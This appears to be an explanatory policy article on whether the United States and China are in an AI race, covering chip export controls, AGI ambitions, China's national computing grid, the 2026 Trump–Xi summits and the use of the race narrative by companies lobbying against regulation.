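# Is there an AI race between states, and what does the concentration of leading AI firms in one country change?

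## What would make AI development a race between states?

The "AI race" is a common name for the competition between the United States and China to develop and use artificial intelligence. People use it to mean a competition for military strength, for markets, or to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The name matters because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to put speed before caution and to hold its rival back. Whether the name fits depends on what counts as a race and who is competing.

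### The companies and the supply chain

Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX (Grok). Several rely on hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft has backed OpenAI and Amazon has backed Anthropic, while Google and Meta are hyperscalers themselves. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. All four have released open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading the trained parameters.

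Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors that developers use for AI. In January 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) put the market share of its leading chips at 90%. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the finest circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hyperscalers and AI developers buy the finished chips by the tens of thousands and link them in data centres. There a developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images and code and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers improve. Similar chips then run the model whenever someone uses it. The computing power used for training and running models is usually called "compute".

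No country controls every link in this chain. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) note that many components of digital infrastructure are so specialised that only a few manufacturers make them. A large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Taiwan's disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two leading AI powers.

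### How the phrase spread

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and called for building China's "first-mover advantage". It set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also acknowledged gaps, including in high-end chips, and much of it dealt with industrial upgrading, an ageing population and public services. The same year Vladimir Putin declared that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019 that view was commonplace in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank.

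Some writers objected early to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that even talk of a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, as an actual race could. Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America, disputed the assumption that the winner takes all in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019). He noted that Chinese companies had put billions of dollars into American AI firms, American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers in the two countries wrote papers together. American export controls have since cut some of those ties, but his other example holds up better. Software that predicts cancer more accurately helps patients in both countries, whoever writes it. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, went further in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and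 denied that an AI arms race existed.

These critics had little effect on the vocabulary. In a televised debate in late 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned that America might be losing the AI arms race to China. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the arms-race frame has taken over AI policy debate since 2022. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a free model that works through problems step by step, reportedly at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs. Technology stocks fell sharply. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in October 1957.

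*DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (Malik, 2025) argues that the comparison to Sputnik revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also rejects the Sputnik label, but still describes a race and calls R1 a new chapter in it. R1's release also differs from Sputnik's launch in that a private company, rather than a state, was responsible, and it let anyone, including Americans, download the model.

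### Race, rivalry and arms race

A race is a contest in which rivals speed up in response to each other because each expects to gain by being first or to lose by being second. Rivalry is broader, since two states can distrust each other, spy on each other and compete for allies for decades without either changing how fast its companies build AI. Commercial competition also makes companies hurry, but a company that comes second can usually keep selling its products. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, sees AI as largely a commercial contest, with dozens of private firms chasing profit, and would measure success by revenue and market share.

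Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* for a stricter definition, in which a race needs a clearly defined goal state. They say this is why nobody speaks of a GDP race, since no level of national income would end it. The only such goal they can find in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. By that standard, two states would not be racing if each sped up AI development to gain a large and durable military edge over the other, short of world domination. That seems too strict, because such states would behave much as racers do and would face the same temptation to skimp on safety.

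"Arms race" has an even narrower meaning among scholars of international relations. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of the pressure of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies must also be closely interdependent, and their capabilities roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

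The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but the case for an arms race fails on spending. Scharre cites an estimate that American defence research on AI came to $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion, and in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put AI's share at roughly 1%. At that share, doubling AI spending in a single year would add only about one percentage point to the growth of the Pentagon's budget. But Wallace's measure would miss a contest that states conducted mostly through private companies, and private money makes up the bulk of AI investment. The two states may therefore be racing in some other way, even though they are not in an arms race in Wallace's sense.

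*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses the term more loosely. It describes arms-race dynamics as already under way, as armies test AI-enabled weapons in smaller wars and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn. This is evidence about the spread of techniques and does not bear on Scharre's budget figures.

### Why warships and warheads are poor comparisons

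Most popular images of an arms race come from the naval competition between Britain and its European rivals that began in the late nineteenth century and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. In both, as Lewis observes, a government could judge who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, even if it couldn't tell from the count how well anyone could use them.

AI has no such unit. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, described machine learning as a bundle of technologies that do everything from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and doubted that anyone could say what being "better" at it would mean for a whole country. Most of these uses are civilian. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), which did expect arms races in AI, compared the technology to electricity or the combustion engine and predicted many separate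 contests rather than a single one between the United States and China. General-purpose models have since combined many of these technologies in single systems, which weakens the point about separate technologies. The point about civilian use still holds, because the same model can help a hospital and an army.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to a countable unit. Estimates of how many each country holds give some indication of its capacity, but not of what its models can do or how widely its people use them. Rendall and colleagues argue that if AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise, two governments can look at the same situation and each believe that it is stronger, which is one of the ways wars begin.

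### The security dilemma

A state may speed up its AI development without trying to win a race. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Scharre thinks this describes military competition in AI better than the term "arms race" does, and his main example is speed.

Suppose one army lets software select and fire at targets because machines react faster than people, while a neighbouring army still requires an officer to approve each shot. The neighbour's commanders now expect to lose any clash in which seconds count, whatever the first army intended, so they automate too. They face this pressure even if the software makes bad decisions, as long as it makes them quickly. Neither side gains an advantage, and both now have forces that could escalate a fight faster than their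 leaders could stop it.

Scharre adds a qualification from another political scientist, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad for a state, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from how the rival responds, and sometimes arming is the rational choice even when a response is certain. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) extends the dilemma from weapons to AI development in general. When either country accelerates its investment, the other sees a sign of aggressive intent and responds, and the first then takes that response as proof that the threat was real.

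### Firms, state-backed firms and states

The term "AI race" covers several simultaneous contests. *AGI*, a set of lecture slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), lists competitions for research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses, as well as national strategies. The more important difference between contests is who sets the pace.

Firms race each other when each hurries to release a better model before its competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would do this even if no government took an interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who holds that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

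In a race between states, governments choose the goal and the pace, as the US and Soviet governments did in the race to the Moon. In a race between firms, governments can back their own firms with money, electricity or protection from foreign competitors, or cut off those competitors' supplies, but the firms still decide what to build. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set its 2017 targets. The government came in afterwards to widen the effort.

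It can be hard to tell from outside which of these is happening. Around the time of R1's release, three other Chinese labs announced models that they said matched or beat a leading OpenAI model. CSIS thought the timing likely meant that the Chinese government had orchestrated the releases. But the companies could also have chosen similar dates without government orders, because they were watching each other's launches and a national holiday was approaching.

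A race among firms might also grow into one among states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game, held between 2020 and 2024, in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Technology firms generally began to race each other first, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Blocs then typically formed along national lines, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. The findings rely on the recollections of three facilitators, and the game was designed to resemble a race. They are therefore little evidence of how likely a race is, but they offer a plausible account of how one could spread from companies to governments.

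### Three tests

Whether the American and Chinese states are racing comes down to three questions about their conduct and their prospects.

*Do the states pursue the same goal?* A race needs at least two competitors trying to win the same thing. If one government wanted AGI above all and the other wanted to use existing AI in its factories and hospitals, they could compete hard without being in the same race. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, can shift power between states as much as invention does. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which adopted industrial technology early, but grew 7% in Russia, which lagged.

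Wallace's condition about the pressure of rivalry, applied to AI, is that each state speeds up because the other does. Rapid growth in both countries is not enough to show this, since both may be responding to the same commercial opportunity. Better evidence would be a decision that officials made after a move by the rival and would not otherwise have made. Speeches are weaker evidence, because a politician or company that wants a subsidy or lighter rules for other reasons can cite a foreign threat.

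*Does being first bring a lasting gain?* Arbel and Tokson think it seldom would, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. They concede that leads in advanced lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. The answer may therefore differ between models and the chips they run on. It may also depend on when the lead is gained. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first, but that it is less clear whether coming second or third mattered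 so much in the Cold War. Governments also act on the gain they expect, so two of them could race even if being first would bring no lasting gain.

A contest may pass one of these tests and fail another. If each state speeds up because of the other but neither can keep its gains, they are in a security dilemma, and an agreement to slow down could leave both better off. If each pursues the same goal for its own reasons, restraint by one would not slow the other, because the other was not reacting to it.

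## Are the American and Chinese governments racing, and for the same thing?

The White House begins its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, compared the plan with China's latest Five-Year Plan. He quotes the American aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Chinese plan uses military metaphors and refers to "fierce international competition". Both governments clearly think they have a rival, but it is harder to tell what each is trying to win, or whether it would act differently without the other.

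### What Washington is trying to win

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. In September 2026, after hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

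"Dominance" has no obvious end point. It could mean having the best models, the most customers or the army that makes the best use of AI. Chorzempa notes that the Action Plan aims to speed up diffusion as well as development, and that its goals include American open-weight models that can rival China's. The plan's main method is deregulation, which leaves companies to supply the money and decide what to build. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan's testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

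The export controls on chips look more like racing, because they slow a competitor down. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and it added more controls in 2023. According to Chan, American policy here aims to keep American technology out of the Chinese military and to keep American frontier models ahead. Few governments want to equip a rival's army, so the military goal would make sense without a race, but trying to stay ahead makes sense only if the lead itself is worth having.

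Washington has not pursued that lead single-mindedly. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell vetted Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip one tier below its best. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured chip sales to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more hawkish, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips and could accept selling it none, but that China would then make its own.

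### What Beijing is trying to win

China's most specific goals concern the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan for putting AI into industry, science, public services and consumer goods. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with AI in use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin think tank MERICS, treats these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where the central government wants effort to go, rather than as hard targets. The detailed planning happens by sector and province.

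The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 extends this approach to 2030. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, notes that the earlier plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the new one focuses on productive use. The new plan also briefly calls for exploring paths towards "general" AI, a phrase analysts disagree about.

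The Chinese government funds both aims. A state guidance fund invests public money alongside private money to steer investors towards chosen industries. Chan reports that China has a new $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund, and that one of its key targets is embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. State investors also back some frontier developers. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said in China Daily (2026) that such investors increasingly bring computing power and data as well as capital. The data company WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, but the founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8%. The shareholdings alone do not give the state control of Moonshot, though the Communist Party has other ways of influencing a company.

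China's leaders describe AI in grander terms than their planners do. In January 2026 Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). In the same speech he warned provincial governments against reckless spending. At a national AI conference in July he said that AI must always remain under human control and criticised countries for invoking national security too broadly over AI, which Mint (2026) read as a veiled reference to the American chip controls.

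The most race-like statement came in September, when an official account of Beijing's thinking by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Chen is responsible for intelligence and counter-intelligence, and his article, as Mint summarises it, listed threats to Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military. It shows that the security services see AI as a contest with America, but is weaker evidence about economic policy, which other ministries run.

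### Does the Chinese government want AGI?

Whether the two governments share a goal depends partly on whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (September 2025) argues that it is not, and calls the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading. Chan likewise told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. *Comprehensive up to date resources*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the newsletter ChinaTalk, which similarly found no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon, no "moonshot" project to build it and no centralised push.

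Johnson (2025) makes the opposing case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Johnson argues that Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and diffusion together, so evidence of diffusion does not count against the pursuit of breakthroughs. On this account, companies' adoption of AI brings growth and legitimacy now, while research on more general systems gives the state control over whatever comes next.

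Johnson cites evidence from 2017 to 2025. The 2017 development plan listed "general" AI models and theory as a research topic. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which set out to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to explore new paths to AGI, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced its own programme. That month Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to seize the initiative in AI, and the AI Plus plan followed in August.

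Much of the answer depends on the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that the phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* is also an ordinary word for "general-purpose", so an official may use the phrase for a chatbot that can draft letters and write code, as opposed to a program that only reads X-rays.

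Some of Johnson's examples fit the modest meaning better. Inner Mongolia's "general AI" competition in 2023 drew more than 120 enterprises and accompanied the launch of a centre for integrating AI with industry. A ministry meeting in June 2025 discussed "general large models" alongside industry-specific ones, a distinction between broad and narrow products. Johnson also acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term.

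Other examples don't depend on how the term is translated. The Beijing institute defined its goal by human abilities, so it is pursuing AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another state-backed route to AGI, in which researchers in Wuhan are testing agents that learn by interacting with real environments, with plans for a nationwide rollout. China's cyberspace regulator warned in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. Chinese officials therefore take very advanced AI seriously, and the state funds research towards it. Johnson goes further and calls AGI central to China's strategy, but the sources he cites don't establish how it ranks among Beijing's other goals.

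The Five-Year Plan supports this more limited reading. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's line on general AI the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but stresses its cautious verb, "explore". Planners may doubt that simply building larger models will lead to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. By contrast, the plan demands "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, a priority Beijing has settled on.

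People in this dispute also tend to compare the ambitions of American companies with the policies of the Chinese government. But Chinese companies want AGI too. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a share listing on pursuing it. The American government leaves the building of frontier models to companies and wants AI adopted widely. The two countries' goals look much more alike than the Wire China's headline suggests when governments are compared with governments and companies with companies.

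### What would settle the dispute?

A government that emphasizes adoption may still be interested in AGI. Chan points out that Chinese developers lack chips and capital, so they have good reason to make models cheaper and put them to use. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get enough compute might behave the same way for a while. In a second, more recent essay, The Wire China argues that analysts who took Beijing's interest in deployment as a lack of interest in AGI were then surprised by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Those models show that the companies are working at the frontier, but they are weak evidence of how the government ranks its goals.

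The trade-offs a government makes would be better evidence. A government trying to build AGI quickly would give scarce chips to a few leading developers even if factories and hospitals had to wait. It might stop those developers from publishing their best models, and it would set targets for what models can do instead of how many people use them. A government that mainly wanted adoption would distribute the chips more widely and judge its success by how much AI was used.

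Beijing faced a choice of this kind when Washington agreed to sell the H200 chip. Chinese buyers placed few orders while the country built up its own chip industry, Bessent said in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected AGI within a few years would have had reason to buy as many of the chips as possible and worry about self-reliance later. Arcesati describes a middle course, in which China uses foreign chips for advanced tasks while Huawei and other domestic suppliers catch up.

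This is fairly good evidence that Beijing values an independent supply of chips above the fastest route to a better model. But Bessent is not a neutral source, because a low number of orders makes American policy look less costly. The choice is also better evidence of the government's priorities than of the companies'. Chinese firms were renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the American rules of November 2026 also restricted.

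### Has Beijing begun to pool its compute?

Beijing is now trying to connect the country's data centres, so ChinaTalk's finding of no centralised push needs updating. The Five-Year Plan calls for a national computing network that would send work to centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the network as a way to get more out of existing chips while American export controls are in place. She cites utilisation rates of about 28% for cloud computing in China and roughly 60% in the United States.

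In July 2026 Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, described three stages for China's national computing grid in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first stage lists all the country's computing resources in one database that updates in real time, and about 70% were already listed. In the second, over the next five years, the grid should start to coordinate tasks within companies or between cooperating firms. The third, in which work moves freely between providers, could take another decade or two.

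Computing capacity can be listed in a database without being available to a central planner. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. The national platform could schedule work on 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of the total.

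A network of this kind is also poorly suited to building a frontier model. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so developers put them close together and join them with very fast connections. Idle chips scattered across several provinces are more useful for running finished models, since different users' questions can go to different data centres. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian report, cites a Chinese industry official's forecast that running models will take up 85% of the country's AI compute. The forecast fits a policy of adoption, though a country with AGI ambitions would also need plenty of compute to serve its users.

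Large clusters are more relevant to AGI. Sugon, a state-backed server maker, announced in July 2026 that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI processors. In September the industry ministry called for more clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*. JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads, the firms in that headline, plan to train large models on their cluster but also to rent it to companies across many industries.

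The Chinese state has begun to organise compute centrally and to encourage clusters that could train very large models, but it has not visibly reserved them for one AGI project. If officials assigned several of these clusters to a single developer for a long training run, that would greatly strengthen the case for Johnson's reading.

### Several races at once

Chan argues that China is running several races rather than one, a claim he also makes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. One is for efficient models that need fewer chips. Another is for adoption at home and abroad, which Chinese developers pursue by releasing open-weight models. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. China is also working to build AI into machines, and the robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid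 robots in 2025. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds a contest over who writes the international rules for AI.

This describes Chinese policy better than a sprint to AGI does, but some of these contests are only loosely races. Chinese developers pursue efficiency partly because they are short of chips, and they would presumably use more compute if they could get it. Adoption has no finish line, and it isn't clear who is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing AI adoption in the two countries contradict each other. In robotics, China has the stronger supply chain, while Chan ranks the American companies Waymo and Tesla as leaders in self-driving technology.

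The contests are also connected, because better chips help a country both train frontier models and run cheap ones for its factories. When Washington restricts China's access to chips to protect the American lead in models, it also makes it harder for China to adopt AI, whatever China wanted the chips for. The two governments could therefore obstruct each other even if they had entirely different plans for AI.

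### Who is responding to whom?

The two governments respond to each other most clearly over chips. China wanted its own semiconductor industry long before the current controls. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of becoming a global leader in all major parts of the industry by 2030. But Chan argues that American action changed the effort's urgency and scope. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and the Biden administration then imposed its own controls. Chinese officials then made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain.

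Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 domestic chips had nearly 41%. Part of that shift happened because American controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best products in China. The rest came from deliberate Chinese policy, such as incentives for data centres to switch to local chips. Schaefer likewise describes the computing network as a policy that Chinese officials shaped around American controls.

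Washington also responds to Chinese moves. The administration began closing loopholes in the controls after a scandal at Nvidia over suspected Chinese espionage, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Chinese companies had been using those loopholes. Each step makes sense as a response to the one before and gives the other side a reason to respond again.

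When the Five-Year Plan called for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology, *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, cited American and European subsidy laws as precedents, Trivium China reports. Chinese planners may be copying their rivals, or they may have already decided on subsidies and found foreign examples to justify them.

Outside chips, much of what the two governments do has domestic causes. Arcesati says China's leaders expect AI to help with an ageing population, weak consumption and climate change, problems that would exist without an American rival. China's 2017 AI plan came five years before the 2022 chip controls. In the United States, companies would spend heavily on data centres anyway because they expect to sell what the centres produce. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different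 Ends in AI* attributes Trump's opposition to AI rules to promises he made to technology executives in return for their support. If that is right, the deregulation would have happened without China, although fear of China makes it easier to defend.

Frontier models fall somewhere in between. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software by itself. Mint reported that officials in Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had. This is the clearest case of a government trying to speed up a model's development in response to a specific advance by its rival, but it is only one case. Beijing also had a defensive motive, since whoever holds such a model can find weaknesses in Chinese networks. That makes its response look more like a security dilemma than a bid for dominance. Chinese companies may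 not need much pushing, since Z.ai's co-founder had already told staff in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself.

Each government also suspects that the other's talk of slowing down is a trick. Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress because America was leading. The same month a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow AI innovation "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic for holding back a rival. Such statements are easy to make, but if officials believe them, an offer of restraint from either side will look to the other like an attempt to gain ground.

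### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that after the May summit in Beijing, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI before the United States had said anything similar. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, doubted that the talks would achieve anything. He said that in earlier talks the Americans wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls.

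Several Chinese participants at an AI conference in Shanghai in July saw those priorities differently. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), they said the American controls can themselves undermine safety by leaving developers with less compute for testing. The argument is convenient for people who want the controls lifted, but it isn't absurd, because a developer with few chips will be tempted to use them on building the next model instead of on testing.

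At the Washington summit in September, the two sides set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's new name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), set the next exchange for November at the latest. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would qualify and what information each side would share.

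When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

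These agreements are some evidence against the idea that each government will sacrifice everything for speed. Trump had long argued that regulating AI would help China win, so even a vague promise of guardrails is a change of position. An incident channel makes sense only if both sides think AI could cause trouble that neither wants.

But rivals can share a hotline and keep racing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set one up in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. Trump and Xi have announced no limits on how large a model either country may train, how many chips it may build or how soon its companies may release a product. They met on the day new American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips took effect. Bessent said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding and that American labs needed to keep their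 lead.

The military understanding could matter most where the security dilemma is strongest, because it addresses the pressure to let machines act because people are too slow. But Bessent's wording covers "major" military operations. A human could approve an attack and still leave software to choose targets once the fighting began, when the pressure for speed is greatest.

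## Who promotes the idea of a race, and can the idea make itself true?

Like governments, American technology companies describe AI as a race. They have done so since 2017, often while asking for contracts, subsidies or lighter rules. Some critics argue that the companies have largely invented the race, and fear that both governments will act on the idea and so bring about a real one.

### What companies have asked for

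American worries about losing to China in AI took hold after China published its development plan in July 2017. That November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would catch up by 2020, be better than America by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, according to AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. The next year Facebook was in trouble because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

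Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many such cases. In one, which The New Yorker reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme like the one that built the first atomic bombs. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Eight years later, The Wire China found no sign of such a project.

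Defence suppliers had a direct interest in the Pentagon's budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon may have wanted their products anyway, so the contracts don't prove that the warnings influenced its spending.

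Companies have also used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, the first American bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how risky their uses were.

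In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and looser copyright limits on training data. The final plan also called for faster construction and more government purchasing. This overlap shows that OpenAI and the administration wanted similar things, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's arguments about China persuaded anyone.

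The same year, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of an industry group who called it "important in the race against China". The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

Companies and investors have since put more money into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs and also funded the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China.

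Companies may find the argument useful in local disputes too. In a Gallup poll in spring 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, argues that the "China threat" gives companies a way to justify building the centres.

### The "dangerous fiction" argument

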